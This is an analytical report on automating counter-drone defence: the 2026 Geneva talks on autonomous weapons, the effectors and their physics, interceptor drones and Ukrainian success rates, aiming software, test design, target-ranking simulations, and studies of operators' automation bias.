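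On the open sea the gun therefore meets most of the proposed limits. Timely intervention is the weakest point, given the 5.4 seconds. The gun is fairly predictable, because its test is simple and engineers can state which speeds and courses will trigger it. A gun that relied on a neural network to recognise drones would be harder to defend as predictable, even if it made fewer mistakes.

The proposal would rule out automatic fire over a town because civilians are present, but guns could still fire if a person approved each shot. Requiring approval makes little difference against a single slow drone, but against 30 it may let more through, killing people the limit is meant to protect. Supporters of the limit can reply that an automatic gun endangers those people every night, including the many nights without a large attack. Which harm is greater depends on how often large attacks come and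 how many rounds and how much wreckage land on homes, which varies from town to town.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, takes a similar position. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. States disagree over whether to add a protocol on autonomy.

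Before the treaty's review conference in November, an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible text but not on whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any one of the treaty's 128 members can block a decision, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

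LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine is also one of the countries that most need automatic drone defence. Its support for a protocol is compatible with that need if the protocol restricts weapons that attack people and allows ones that attack drones.

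The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It pointed out that only a month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call for negotiations.

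A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some observers and former officers now want states to prepare for talks outside the UN framework, where no single country could block a text. States negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty that way, but it binds only the countries that joined, which do not include the United States, Russia or Israel.

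## Interceptor drones and aiming software: automating the last stage

The Phalanx automates the decision to fire as well as the aiming. Much of the newer equipment automates only the steps after that decision. A person picks the target, and software then steers an interceptor drone into it or points a gun at it. Whether that is safe depends on how the effector works, how often it hits, and whether anyone can still stop it once it is on its way.

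### What each effector needs

| Effector | Time to take effect | More than one drone | Harm from a miss or a wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer | Seconds, if it works at all | Every drone in the beam that needs the signal | Friendly radios and navigation may fail; the drone may crash anywhere or fly on |
| Gun | Seconds to aim, about one second of flight | One after another until the magazine is empty | Bullets land kilometres away |
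| Missile | Often tens of seconds | One per missile | The missile may find another aircraft; heavy debris |
| Interceptor drone | About 30 seconds to launch, then the flight | One per interceptor | Two wrecks, perhaps with a live warhead |
| Laser | Seconds of steady aim | One after another | The beam carries on past the target |
| Microwave beam | Microseconds to seconds | Every drone in the beam | Friendly electronics may fail; people must stay out of the beam |

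A jammer drowns out a radio signal that the drone needs. If both transmitters radiate evenly in all directions, the jammer's advantage at the drone is

advantage = (P_jammer / P_pilot) × (d_pilot / d_jammer)²

where P is the power of each transmitter and d its distance from the drone. With equal power, a jammer 1 km away is 25 times as strong as a pilot 5 km away. What happens next depends on how the maker programmed the drone to react to a lost signal. It may hover, land, fly home or carry on. Jafari and Anbarjafari (2026), in *A Multi-Physics Simulation Framework for High-Power Microwave Counter-Unmanned Aerial System Design*, point out that jamming fails against drones that fly themselves or trail a fibre-optic cable.

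A machine-gunner has to aim more than 20 metres ahead of a quadcopter that crosses the line of fire 800 metres away at 20 metres per second. Missiles steer themselves and reach much further, but a battery with eight ready can stop at most eight drones before it reloads. Missiles can also cost far more than the drones they stop. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) puts a Patriot missile at over $3 million and a Shahed at as little as $35,000.

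A laser has to stay on one spot until it burns through, and it needs clear air. If it takes five seconds on each drone and two more to turn to the next, it can stop at most three in the 20 seconds that the imaginary air base had to stop the jet-powered drone. A microwave beam is much wider and damages electronics by inducing voltages in a drone's wiring. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025), in *Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, call high-power microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, reports that the Pentagon will soon test the programme's first systems, which include both kinds of beam, at the bases themselves.

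### A microwave weapon in simulation

Jafari and Anbarjafari modelled a 25-kilowatt microwave transmitter with a dish 60 cm across. The electric field at the drone halves when the distance doubles, from 495 volts per metre at 20 metres to 247 at 40. For each electronic part they turned the field E into a probability of damage:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(E − E₅₀) / σ))

E₅₀ is the field that damages the part half the time, and σ sets how gradually the risk rises around it.

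Their simple calculation assumes an ideal shot. They then simulated 10,000 shots, randomly varying the transmitter's power, the aim, the length and angle of the drone's wires and the toughness of its parts. At 20 metres the simple calculation gave an 83 per cent chance of a kill and the simulation gave 51 per cent, so the simple figure was about 60 per cent too high. At 35 metres the figures were 29 and 16.5 per cent, an overstatement of 76 per cent.

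Most of the gap comes from the angle of the wires. A wire picks up the most energy when it lies parallel to the wave's electric field, and the wires in a flying drone seldom do. Misalignment can only weaken the effect, so the direction of the result is convincing.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the paper is inconsistent. It counts a drone as stopped if any one of five parts fails, including the satellite-navigation receiver, for which E₅₀ is 150 and σ is 30. At 40 metres, the formula gives a 96 per cent chance of destroying that receiver alone, yet in the paper's table the simple calculation gives only 20 per cent for the whole drone. The abbreviated code in the paper tests a single part, using the values for the motor controller. That test may be more realistic than the five-part rule, since a drone that loses satellite navigation can often keep flying.

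The simulation's margin of error of one percentage point reflects only the number of simulated shots, not possible mistakes in the assumptions, and nobody aimed a real beam at a real drone. The paper mentions a microwave weapon called Leonidas that reportedly stopped all 49 drones in a 2024 field test, but it cites a NATO report from 2021, which predates the test.

At full power the beam has to stay on the drone for about 1.5 seconds at 20 metres and six seconds at 40. Short pulses of 500 kilowatts would need only microseconds. The paper estimates that they have a 90 per cent chance of a kill at 88 metres, though elsewhere it puts that distance at about 45 metres for the same peak power. For safety, members of the public would have to stay 161 metres away along the axis of the continuous beam, nine times the 18 metres at which the simple calculation gives a 90 per cent chance of a kill.

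Software that assigned shots using the 83 per cent figure would move on to the next drone too soon. A second burst would raise the 51 per cent chance of success to less than the 76 per cent expected if the bursts were independent, because a drone whose wires lay at a bad angle for the first burst may still be at that angle for the second. The system has to check whether each drone has come down.

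### How an interceptor drone reaches its target

An interceptor drone is a small, fast aircraft that rams its target or explodes beside it. Yurii Cherevashenko, a Ukrainian air force commander cited in 24 Kanal's *Дроны-перехватчики сбивают почти половину "Шахедов"*, said Ukraine uses these drones where fighter jets would be too expensive and mobile gun crews cannot reach the target.

| Phase | Flown by hand | With automatic homing |
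|---|---|---|
| Launch on a radar cue | A person launches | A person launches |
| Approach | A pilot steers by video and reported positions | A pilot steers, with some help from software |
| Final homing | The pilot steers into the target | The pilot presses a button and software steers |

In the launch phase, a radar or other sensor gives the crew the target's position and heading. One crew interviewed in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian interceptor drones tear through Russian Shahed swarms* said a launch takes roughly 30 seconds. The interceptor then has to climb, because Shaheds often fly 4 to 5 km up. Climbing to 4,500 metres at 40 metres per second takes almost two minutes. A propeller-driven Shahed covers more than 5 km in that time, so the crew needs its position and heading while it is still far away.

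For the final phase, the software picks out the target's pixels in the camera image. If the target stays at the same bearing while it gets closer, the two aircraft are going to collide, so the software steers to stop it drifting across the view. A common rule is

a = N × V × ω

where a is the sideways acceleration, N a constant of about 3, V the closing speed and ω the rate at which the bearing changes, in radians per second. Suppose the interceptor flies at 80 metres per second and the Shahed at 50. From behind, they close at 30 metres per second, and a drift of two degrees per second requires an acceleration of about 3 metres per second squared. Head-on they close at 130, and the same drift requires nearly 14. A chase from behind is easier to fly but takes much longer.

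The imaginary air base shows how tight the timing is, even if the drone flies so low that the interceptor doesn't need to climb. The slower drone is 6 km away when the radar detects it and 4.5 km away when the interceptor takes off 30 seconds later. They meet head-on after another 35 seconds, about 2.8 km from the base. If the interceptor misses and takes ten seconds to turn, it is at least 500 metres behind and needs another 17 seconds to catch up, which is just possible before the drone reaches the 1 km line.

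The faster drone, at 125 metres per second, is only 2,250 metres away at launch. The interceptor meets it 11 seconds later, inside the line, and cannot catch up if it misses. This calculation allows no time for identifying the drone or deciding what to do.

### Ukraine's success rates

No outside body appears to have measured how often Ukraine's interceptors hit their targets. The published figures come from officials and crews, who count different things.

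| Success rate | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, October 2025 | "Successful destroying", not defined |
| Over 60% | National Security and Defense Council, 2026 | Missions, not defined |
| About 24% | Calculated from the commander-in-chief's figures, February 2026 | Drones destroyed per sortie |
| About 95% | One crew | Its own sorties |

Zelenskyy gave the first figure in a Fox News interview quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy reveals cost and efficiency rate of interceptor drones* (2025), where he also mentioned using two or three interceptors against one Shahed. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine published the second. The third, which is much lower, is based on a statement by Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, who said interceptors had flown about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed more than 1,500 drones,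 according to Military Times.

These figures may all be accurate. If each interceptor has a 24 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n hits is

1 − 0.76ⁿ

which is 56 per cent for three interceptors and 67 per cent for four. "Over 60 per cent" could therefore be the rate per target and 24 per cent the rate per flight. For planning, the lower figure matters more, because it determines how many interceptors a base needs. At $4,000 each and 4.2 sorties per kill, a kill costs about $17,000 even if no interceptor comes back, which is still about half the lowest price quoted for a Shahed.

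The crew's claim of 95 per cent is hard to take literally, because they also said they lose at most one drone in ten sorties, and one failure in ten is 90 per cent. Even an accurate figure from one very good crew would tell us little about how other crews perform. Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році* reports that 170 of the more than 300 air force interceptor crews in one analysis had shot down no attack drones in 2026. Some may have had few targets, but an average over all crews still hides wide differences between them.

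A shortage of interceptors probably wasn't the cause. Units received more than 1,500 a day in December and January. At that rate, they would have received 42,000 in February, nearly seven times the number of sorties. Unless Syrskyi's count was incomplete, trained crews, radar cues and good weather were scarcer than interceptors. Cherevashenko also expected better weather to help and said improved radar coverage made the crews' work easier. Automatic homing may help an inexperienced pilot, but it doesn't replace the radar needed to locate a Shahed.

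Officials more often quote the interceptors' share of all kills. The air force put it at a third of aerial targets in early 2026, and Cherevashenko later said 40 per cent. By June, Syrskyi credited interceptors with most kills and more than 3,500 drones in May, according to Holovne v Ukraini's *Сирський: Більшість “шахедів” збивають дрони-перехоплювачі* (2026). In Interfax-Ukraine's *National Guard commander*, the head of the National Guard says interceptors sometimes account for more than 10 per cent of Shaheds shot down, apparently counting only his own crews' kills. A rising share shows that the interceptors matter, but the share would also rise if the missile batteries ran short of ammunition.

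Ukraine's overall interception rate rose over the same period, from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March, according to Kossov (2026) in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*. These averages include some very bad days. The Institute for Science and International Security calculates in its *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* that 45 per cent of all the drones Russia launched on 11 December hit something.

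Jet-powered drones then undid part of the gain. In September 2026, Ukraine stopped 55 per cent of them, compared with more than 90 per cent of the ordinary type, according to UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds" currently stands at 55%*. The rate for jets had reached 77 per cent by the last week of November, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Even so, 255 jets got through, compared with roughly 70 other drones. Interceptors do not account for all of the recovery. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that fighter aircraft play a significant role and that faster interceptors are still being tested.

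Russia has also tried to defeat the interceptors. Military Times reports rear-facing infrared spotlights that blind the pilot's camera, air-to-air missiles on some drones, and foam-and-plywood decoys that make up about a third of mass attacks. The spotlights could defeat homing software too, since it uses the same kind of camera. Homing software also doesn't solve the problem of decoys, because it steers an interceptor into a decoy as accurately as into a Shahed.

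### Bumblebee at Fort Benning

The American Bumblebee is a quadcopter that weighs less than 9 kg and rams small drones. Soldiers fly Version 1 into the target by hand. On Version 2, the operator presses a button for the last part of the flight, and the drone locks on and flies itself into the target, according to a task force officer in SIGNAL Magazine's *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting*. The Bumblebee has been tested out to 900 metres, and a battery lasts about 20 to 25 minutes.

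In July 2026, soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment tested Version 2 of the Bumblebee interceptor at Fort Benning, Georgia, for JIATF 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Janes' *Special Report* (2026), whose reporter watched the interceptors' video feed, describes one low-altitude attempt in which the Bumblebee locked on to its target and then lost it. In a handful of others, it flew close, missed, and hit on a later attempt. An operator said the software had trouble recognising drones in front of trees and did better against blue sky. The task force's senior enlisted adviser, Kellen Rowley, said the technology was "definitely not there yet", although he had seen marked improvement.

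The Army's own article, *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense* (Scher, 2026), is more confident. It says the drone tracks and intercepts by itself "with operator oversight" and lets commanders protect sites without risking lives or property on the ground, but it gives no measurements. *US Army to debut FPV Bumblebee V2 drone interceptor next month* (Fletcher, 2026) supports part of the safety claim by explaining that a collision produces no blast and no bullets. But a 9 kg aircraft falling at 30 metres per second carries about 4,000 joules, easily enough to kill someone, and the target falls as well.

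Scher writes that a collision disables both aircraft, but Janes saw several Bumblebees hit their targets and fly back.

Rowley thinks the drone's main value is that it doesn't need an experienced pilot. The April test at Fort Bragg used soldiers with little training, but the July test used experienced operators so that differences in pilot skill wouldn't affect the comparison. That is a sensible way to study the software, but it couldn't show how well the drone works for novices. Rowley wants them to fly it in the next test.

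Nobody has published the number of attempts and hits in the July test, so its success rate can't be calculated. Roaten, in *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor*, calls the test the first formal assessment after nine weeks of evaluation that year, and reports that the Pentagon had placed no orders under a $500 million contract covering Bumblebee and two other drones. One of those two, the Merops interceptor, moved faster, becoming an established Army programme in 142 days, according to Newdick (2026) in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*. The officials and operators in Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* agreed that Bumblebee's autonomous targeting was not ready for production.

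### Guns that aim themselves

BLADE is a radar and software package for the remotely operated gun that many US Army vehicles already carry. The radar follows a drone, and the software keeps calculating where the drone and the bullets will meet and turns the gun to that point. *BLADE cuts down drones at Project Flytrap 4.0* (Rider, 2025) reports that soldiers in Poland used BLADE with a .50 calibre machine gun on 1 August 2025 to shoot down several drones at 500 to 800 metres. Some of the drones were in the air together, and the gun hit two of them seconds apart.

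The range and the quick second hit were observed, but the reports come from the team that developed the system. Rider does not report how many drones escaped, how many rounds the gun fired or whether the targets manoeuvred. An officer who sat between the gunner and the radar operator said he understood the basic steps within an hour, but that crews would need more training to carry them out quickly.

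A second Army project is trying to do the same from a moving vehicle, which is harder because the software has to correct for the vehicle's motion as well as the drone's. *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (Barth, 2026) reports that the project's gun destroyed drones in April 2026 and that the results were "promising", but does not give those results. Tom's Hardware reports that the Army has also tested a driverless pickup with a shotgun turret, for drones 10 to 100 metres away. A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses that band in 4.5 seconds, leaving little time for anyone to approve the shot.

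Software on a rifle can choose when to fire, but the soldier still has to aim. With the Israeli SMASH sight, which the British and US armies have bought, the soldier marks the drone and holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when the barrel points to where the bullet is predicted to hit the drone. Until then, the soldier can cancel the shot by letting go of the trigger. The Army is also developing jammers and lasers light enough to mount on a rifle.

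### Tests that are too easy

Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that the Pentagon's testing creates false confidence in new counter-drone equipment. They say that testers often use unrealistic imitations of enemy drones and that tests of electromagnetic weapons reproduce real conditions poorly.

An easy test target can hide different weaknesses in each effector. Aiming software that predicts a straight course does well against a drone that flies straight. A jammer may stop a shop-bought quadcopter every time but have no effect on one with a fibre-optic cable, and testing homing software against clear sky will not reveal its trouble with trees. The microwave simulation points to the same problem, because a drone fixed on a stand at a favourable angle would come close to the ideal case, so a test would give a result nearer 83 per cent than 51.

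More tests of the same kind would not solve this. If a system hits ten targets out of ten, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true hit rate is above 74 per cent (since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05), but only against the same targets flown in the same way. Despite its criticism, the CNAS study recommends that the Pentagon move microwave weapons into established programmes. That is compatible with the recommendation for harder tests if the tests come first.

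Testing has improved since. *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology* (Feeney, 2026) describes a May 2026 event called Warden, where 17 companies tried lasers, jammers and one interceptor against more than a dozen types of drone, including a swarm. The companies collected their own data, and Army staff used new government guidelines for such tests to compare it with the drones' actual flight paths. This comparison shows when a tracker loses its target, but the Army published no scores. *Pentagon's C-UAS organization testing new red-air UAS* (Roaten) reports that JIATF 401 also used several kinds of target drone at Fort Benning.

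### When the software changes targets

The argument for automating only the last stage is that a person has already judged the target and accepted responsibility. The software then takes over a task that people do badly; Rowley called changing speed in the final phase the hardest part for any operator to master. Accurate aim also reduces harm, because fewer bullets miss and the crew needs fewer interceptors. Since the 1950s, heat-seeking missiles have steered themselves to targets that a person has chosen. Directive 3000.09 classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets an operator has selected.

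But the operator approved one particular drone, and the software follows a patch of pixels. If the drone passes in front of trees, the software may lose it, as the Bumblebee did, and then has to search for it. The region that could contain the drone grows quickly. If the drone can change its velocity by 10 metres per second every second, it may be up to

r = ½ × 10 × t²

metres from the predicted position after t seconds. After two seconds r is 20 metres. After five it is 125 metres, and the area to search is 39 times as large. The software may find a bird there, or a friendly drone, and lock on to that instead. When a crew sends three interceptors after one Shahed, the most similar object nearby may be another interceptor. Hawley's explanation of the F/A-18 loss in 2003 involves the same kind of error, a missile that found a jet near the point where its supposed target should have been.

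A camera alone has trouble preventing this because it measures angles, not sizes. A light aeroplane with 11-metre wings looks as wide at 440 metres as a Shahed does at 100 metres. The software also needs the distance, from the ground radar or an onboard sensor.

The objection is serious, but simple rules deal with much of it. The software can break off the attack if it doesn't find the target again within a second or two, and it can require the operator to approve any new lock. It can also keep the drone below a set height and inside a set area, which would protect airliners but not a helicopter landing at the base. Without such rules, the operator's approval of one target extends to whatever the camera finds next. Automatic homing that follows them is one of the better uses of automation in this stage, provided that testers count wrong locks as well as misses. None of the published accounts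 of Bumblebee gives both counts.

Automatic homing also leaves the pilot to decide when to start it. The crew quoted by UNITED24 Media try to let a Shahed pass populated areas before they attack. Without air resistance, a drone hit at 4,500 metres while flying at 50 metres per second would land about 1.5 km further on. The pilot has to know what lies along that path, which a camera pointed at the target doesn't show.

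### Recall and abort

An interceptor drone can turn away until shortly before impact, so an operator can abort an attack already under way and may be able to recall the drone for another use. A gunner cannot abort or recall a bullet after firing it. Turning off a laser or microwave beam stops further damage but does not repair the damage already done.

That changes the order of the engagement cycle. A crew can launch at an unknown track and inspect it through the interceptor's camera on approach before deciding whether to attack. At the air base, the crew could use the 35-second flight to the slower drone to identify it. Launching an interceptor by mistake uses some battery charge, while launching a missile by mistake may kill a friendly crew.

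If the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react and the radio link adds 0.2, the last chance to abort comes 1.7 seconds before impact, even if the interceptor can turn instantly. In a head-on approach with a closing speed of 130 metres per second, the interceptor is then 221 metres from its target. In a chase from behind, with a closing speed of 30 metres per second, it is 51 metres away. On a camera 640 pixels wide with a 40-degree field of view, a Shahed with a 2.5-metre wingspan is about ten pixels across at 221 metres and 43 at 51 metres. A chase from behind therefore gives the operator a much better look before the last chance to abort, but the flight takes longer.

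An abort command also needs a working radio link, and one reason for putting homing software on board is that the enemy may jam that link. The designer must choose what the interceptor does when it loses contact. If it carries on, jamming can't save the target, but nobody can correct a mistake. If it breaks off, the enemy can protect any Shahed by jamming the link. Carrying on is usually the better choice over open country during a large attack, but near an airport the interceptor should break off.

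A recalled interceptor needs somewhere to land, and if it carries explosives it must first make its fuse safe. It also flies towards the base, as an attacking drone would. Unless the defenders' display shows its position and marks it as friendly, they may mistake it for an attacker, or mistake an attacker for a returning friendly drone. American officials first thought the second mistake had happened at Tower 22.

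## Experiments and simulations: time saved and errors added

The imaginary air base had 80 seconds to identify propeller-driven drones and decide how to respond, and 20 seconds for jet-powered ones. Simulations and experiments give some idea of how much of that time automation can save when many drones arrive together, and which errors it adds.

### Ten drones at once

In this example, which uses illustrative rather than measured numbers, ten drones arrive together. As before, an operator who needs 20 seconds for each drone can handle four of the slower type or one of the faster. If software identifies the drones and the operator approves each result in 5 seconds, the operator can handle all ten of the slower type with 30 seconds to spare, but only four of the faster type.

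With the software, the operator can handle four times as many drones in both cases, but still makes no decision on six of the ten faster ones. Approving all ten in 20 seconds would leave two seconds for each, which is barely enough time to read a label.

An approved engagement also needs a free effector. The table gives the most drones that each stage can handle, assuming that every shot hits.

| Stage | 50 m/s | 125 m/s |
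|---|---|---|
| Operator alone, 20 s per drone | 4 | 1 |
| Operator approving the software's result, 5 s per drone | 16 | 4 |
| Launcher with eight missiles ready | 8 | 8 |
| Laser with a 2 km range, 5 s per drone and 2 s to turn | 3 | 1 |

The laser does badly because the slower drones take only 20 seconds to fly from 2 km to the 1 km line, and the faster ones take eight. The defence can stop no more drones than its slowest stage can handle. With the missiles, the software raises the total from four to eight against the slower drones and from one to four against the faster ones, but it makes no difference with the laser. Against the slower drones, a base with one laser would gain more from a second laser than from identification software.

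The example also assumes that each drone appears as one symbol. If three sensors each display their own symbol for every drone, the operator has 30 to approve, which takes 150 seconds. Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, an interview produced in partnership with the manufacturer L3Harris, argues that duplicate alerts are a major source of workload and that software should merge them first. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells such software and includes no measurements. An opinion article in Small Wars Journal claims that six or more data streams paralyse operators, but acknowledges that it relies on observation rather than any single study.

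### Waiting for sensors to agree

Software also needs time to gather evidence. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, measured this time in a digital twin, a simulation that runs real autopilot software in a virtual world. Two drones and a ground vehicle guard a 400-metre stretch of coast. The software gathers evidence of an intruder and obtains human approval, then sends one drone to intercept the intruder and sends the vehicle to observe it. The experiments measured whether and when such a mission began, but not whether the drone stopped the intruder.

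The software requests approval only after a radar and a radio receiver detect the same object within three seconds of each other and a camera then confirms it. In 20 runs with an intruder approaching from the front, the mission began an average of 12.2 seconds after the first detection. The researchers used a script that approved each request at once, so this average includes no time for human deliberation.

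Almost all of the 12.2 seconds passed while the intruder flew into the range of one sensor after another. A microphone picked it up first, the radio receiver 6.8 seconds later, the radar after 10.9 seconds and the camera after 12. A longer-range radar and camera would have saved several seconds, but a faster computer would have saved almost nothing. The figure also depends on the intruder's speed. At 6 metres per second, the intruder flew about 73 metres in 12.2 seconds, a distance that a drone flying at 50 metres per second would cover in 1.5. So it would be wrong to subtract 12.2 seconds from the air base's 80.

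Requiring three sensors to agree protects friendly aircraft, but it also lets through any attacker that one of the sensors misses. The software started no mission in 60 runs in which the evidence conflicted or arrived too late, or approval was missing. With 20 runs of each kind, the true failure rate for any one of them could still be as high as 16 per cent. The software also started no mission in 40 runs in which the intruder came from the rear or far to the east, where the fixed camera never saw it. Switching off the radar, the radio receiver or the camera also prevented missions from starting.

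Borghoff and colleagues then delayed the approval. Every run produced a mission when the delay was ten seconds or less, but none did at 20 seconds, because the evidence had expired. The designers had set each confirmation to last ten seconds, and the camera kept renewing it for about 8.5 seconds, so the approver had about 18.5 seconds to act. The unaided operator in the queue example, who takes 20 seconds per drone, would never approve one in time. An operator who takes 5 seconds would reach only three of ten drones that the camera had confirmed together. A longer expiry time would help the operator but would also allow approvals based on an old position.

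In another test, the researchers fed the software forged radar, radio and camera reports of a drone that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat in all 20 runs. A script stood in for the human approver, and a mission began in the ten runs where it approved but in none of the ten where it refused. Human approval can therefore block a deception that the software accepts, but only if the person recognises it. The test does not show whether a person who saw matching reports from three sensors would refuse.

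The simulation also exposed a design error. In an early version, the software issued a new mission each time it reconfirmed the threat, so a single approval led to several missions. It chose the nearest drone again for each mission and sent both drones to the same target, and they collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning each target only once.

### How software ranks targets

When a base has more attackers than shots, the order of the shots matters. The simplest rule is to shoot the nearest drone first. A more careful one estimates how much harm each shot would prevent on average:

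harm prevented = P(hostile) × P(hit) × harm if the drone gets through

Suppose two tracked drones are certainly hostile. One is carrying a small charge towards a car park, where it would do 2 units of harm, and a shot has a 90 per cent chance of hitting it. The other is heading for a fuel store, where it would do 30 units, and a shot has a 50 per cent chance. Shooting at the first prevents 1.8 units of harm on average and shooting at the second prevents 15, so the base should shoot at the second if it has time for only one shot. If the second is still far away, there may be time for both, and it is then better to start with the nearer drone while it is still in range. A good ranking program has to account for these later chances to shoot.

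A program can learn to choose a target for each weapon by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It tries out choices in a simulator, receives a penalty whenever a drone gets through, and adjusts itself so that choices followed by smaller penalties become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) describes a program trained this way over 80 million simulated steps. In the simulation, four weapons defend three circular zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points, against fifty drones. The penalty for each hit is the drone's explosive power, from 1 to 3, multiplied by the value of the zone. The program bases its choices on the state of each weapon, imprecise drone positions and unreliable estimates of explosive power.

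In 500 simulated attacks, damage averaged 40.7 per cent of the greatest possible with the learned ranking and 52.1 per cent with a hand-written rule, a relative reduction of 22 per cent. The damage that remained shows how much the weapons limit the result.

The hand-written rule was a weak opponent, however. It gives each drone the score

w = (1 / e) × Σ d / (v × r)

where e is the drone's explosive power, d its distance from a zone, v the zone's value and r its radius, with the sum taken over all three zones. The drone with the lowest score comes first. In this simulation v × r is 20 for the least valuable zone and 200 for the most valuable, so a metre of distance from the least valuable zone counts ten times as much. A drone with the smallest charge, about to hit the centre of the zone worth 2, scores 0.92. One with the largest charge, about to hit the centre of the zone worth 10, scores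 0.98. The rule would therefore shoot the drone that threatens 2 points of damage before the one that threatens 30.

If the code follows the printed formula, some of the improvement came from replacing a poor rule rather than from learning. Palmas mentions a rule that minimises expected loss, which would have been a fairer comparison, but does not report testing it.

Palmas offers the program as decision support, with a person approving or changing its recommendations. But the four weapons each recharge in half a second, so together they could fire up to eight shots a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. The simulation included no such person, so its results describe the program acting alone. Every simulated object was a hostile drone, so the simulation could not measure how often the program would target a friendly one.

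### Matching defenders to attackers

If the effectors are interceptor drones, the software must also assign each one to an attacker. Suppose interceptor A can reach the first attacker in 5 seconds and the second in 6, while interceptor B needs 8 and 20. Both attackers will arrive in 10 seconds. A "greedy" rule picks the quickest pairing first, so it sends A after the first attacker and B after the second, which B cannot reach in time. Sending A after the second attacker and B after the first stops both.

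Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated six defending drones against ten attackers using joint matching of this kind. Their program weighs each defender's flight time against how critical the attacker is. An attacker is more critical if, for example, it will reach the protected zone sooner or seems to be a hub in the swarm's communications. The program repeats the matching as the attackers move, but limits how often a defender can switch targets because each switch wastes flying time.

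With perfect sensing, the defenders intercepted 99.9 per cent of attackers over 5,000 runs. When the sensors sometimes missed attackers and gave uncertain positions, the defenders intercepted 85.6 per cent. If interceptions are independent, the chance of stopping all ten attackers is 0.856¹⁰, or 21 per cent. In a separate set of 100 runs, the full program kept every attacker out in 23 per cent, close to that estimate. A greedy version did so in 7 per cent.

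A better matching algorithm roughly tripled the chance of a clean defence, but better sensing could do much more, since 0.999¹⁰ is 99 per cent. In these runs, removing the part of the program that forecast attackers' movements left the success rate unchanged and cut the average computing time from 2.6 seconds to 0.4. When Pandey and Muniraj made the defenders slower and interception harder, every version of the program did worse, because better matching does not help when no defender can catch an attacker.

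The assumptions generally favoured the defence. The defenders could fly at least three and a half times as fast as the attackers, their communications were secure, and any attacker within a fixed distance of a defender counted as intercepted. Here too, there were no friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the defenders will eventually have no attackers left to deal with, but it doesn't prove that they will stop every attacker before it reaches the zone.

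### How people respond to a machine's advice

Software can cause two kinds of human error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a drone because the software raised no alert. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice from the software, as the Patriot crews did. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in a simulated flying task. People with a reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

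Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on identifying aircraft, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had help from either a human analyst or an algorithm. Those who knew least about AI showed slight algorithm aversion, meaning they tended to reject the algorithm's advice even when they should have accepted it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, an effect that levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser's competence was described. A short AI course that explains what the software can do but not how it fails could therefore make an operator more trusting than no course would.

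West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). This casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's earlier assumption that ordinary adults would behave much like the military personnel who do such work. The researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified a target, received advice and could then change their answer.

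Military training may be the reason, but the study cannot establish that. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. They answered in May 2025, about two years or more after the public survey, and many people's experience of AI changed in between. The cadets also completed the survey in a median of 12 minutes, so it is a poor guide to how they would behave late in a night shift.

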